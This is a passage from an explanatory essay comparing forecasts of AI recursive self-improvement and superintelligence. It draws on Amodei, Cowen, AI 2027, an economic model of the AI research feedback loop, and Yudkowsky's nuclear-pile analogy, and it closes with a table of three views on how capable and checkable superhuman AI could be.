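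He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. Although a thousand years of progress in ten averages a hundred per year, the two views are consistent if each important discovery takes a few years of experiments, however many run side by side. Little could then arrive in the first year, and a great deal by the tenth.

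The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections, institutions and laws. Amodei argues that such constraints can loosen over time. His example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators approved in nine months because they worked so well. His argument seems reasonable for medicine, where patients and governments badly want the product, but less so for something like nuclear power, which he also mentions.

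Critics on LessWrong asked why AIs should stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years when they could go on improving themselves. Amodei expects them to improve themselves, but thinks other limits will keep the effect on science smaller than people imagine. So he doesn't deny that much better minds are possible, but he thinks they would achieve only somewhat more than a large number of geniuses during those years.

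### What current forecasts assume

Forecasters often give dates for different things. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Both forecasts are for machines that do what the best people do, but in more fields and faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic thinks this hasn't happened yet but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This forecast concerns who does the research, not how capable the resulting minds would be.

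*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes a gain in the quality of intelligence. Its "superhuman AI researcher" can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. Its superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario, AI advances from the first to the second within a few months in 2027. In December 2025 the same group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. In the new model, the speed of progress after coding is automated depends heavily on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments.

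Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a question that is easier to test. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing for training stopped growing, would AI progress still get faster and faster? They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. Their calculation goes roughly like this:

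1. Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms more efficient by about the same percentage.
2. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points.
3. For progress to keep accelerating, those 6.5 points have to make AI research at least 2.7 times as productive. This works out at roughly 15% for each point.
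4. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% for each point, so 6.5 points make research only about 1.8 times as productive.

On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would already exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to its own coding AIs grew 100-fold in six months.

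The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on a single index, so they can't say whether a higher score means a different kind of mind. In part of their model, extra copies of an AI system can make up for lower quality. They infer from earlier research that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 16 to 35% more copies. At that rate, 4 to 20 copies of a system can replace one that scores ten points higher. Someone who expects machines to be qualitatively better than humans would reject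 this trade-off over large gaps in capability, because no number of chimpanzees could replace one mathematician.

They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and much of mathematics, but not at most other work. In that case, people will be able to check the results, though perhaps not understand them, in the areas where machines are furthest ahead.

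Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron releases k more on average. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first such pile, in Chicago in 1942, the radiation rose and then levelled off each time the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further. After the last pull, k was only 1.0006, but the radiation doubled every two minutes. So steady progress today is poor evidence that AI self-improvement will never sustain itself. Fermi knew in advance roughly when his pile would cross the threshold, but nobody can calculate this for AI.

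### What each view predicts

None of the three views implies a date for superintelligence. Even the rate of progress depends partly on things the views don't cover, such as how many chips people make. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between AIs that improve software, AIs that design better chips, and AIs that build more chip factories. If software improvements soon ran out, better chips and more of them could still make machines faster and allow more copies, but after longer delays. So someone who thinks human reasoning is already universal can consistently expect an explosion in speed.

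| View | Pace after human level | Eventual ceiling | Whether people could follow and check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger space of algorithms holds much better minds | Possibly very fast, if machines can find the better designs and have the hardware to run them. Better choices of experiment also reduce waiting. | Far above people in the quality of thought as well as in speed, though still within the laws of physics | People might never understand some results. They could still check many of them, such as proofs that a computer can verify. |
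| Human reasoning is already universal | As fast as chips, copies and experiments allow, which could still be very fast | Much more speed, memory and knowledge, but no ideas that people couldn't learn | People could understand any result if they had enough time. In practice they would fall far behind and have to check samples. |
| Hard problems limit what more intelligence can do | Each improvement is harder than the last, so progress slows unless computing and research effort grow quickly enough to make up for it | Only a little above the best existing methods on the hardest problems, but possibly far above them on others | Usually, because the answers to many hard problems are easy to check. It is often much harder to confirm that an answer is the best possible one. |
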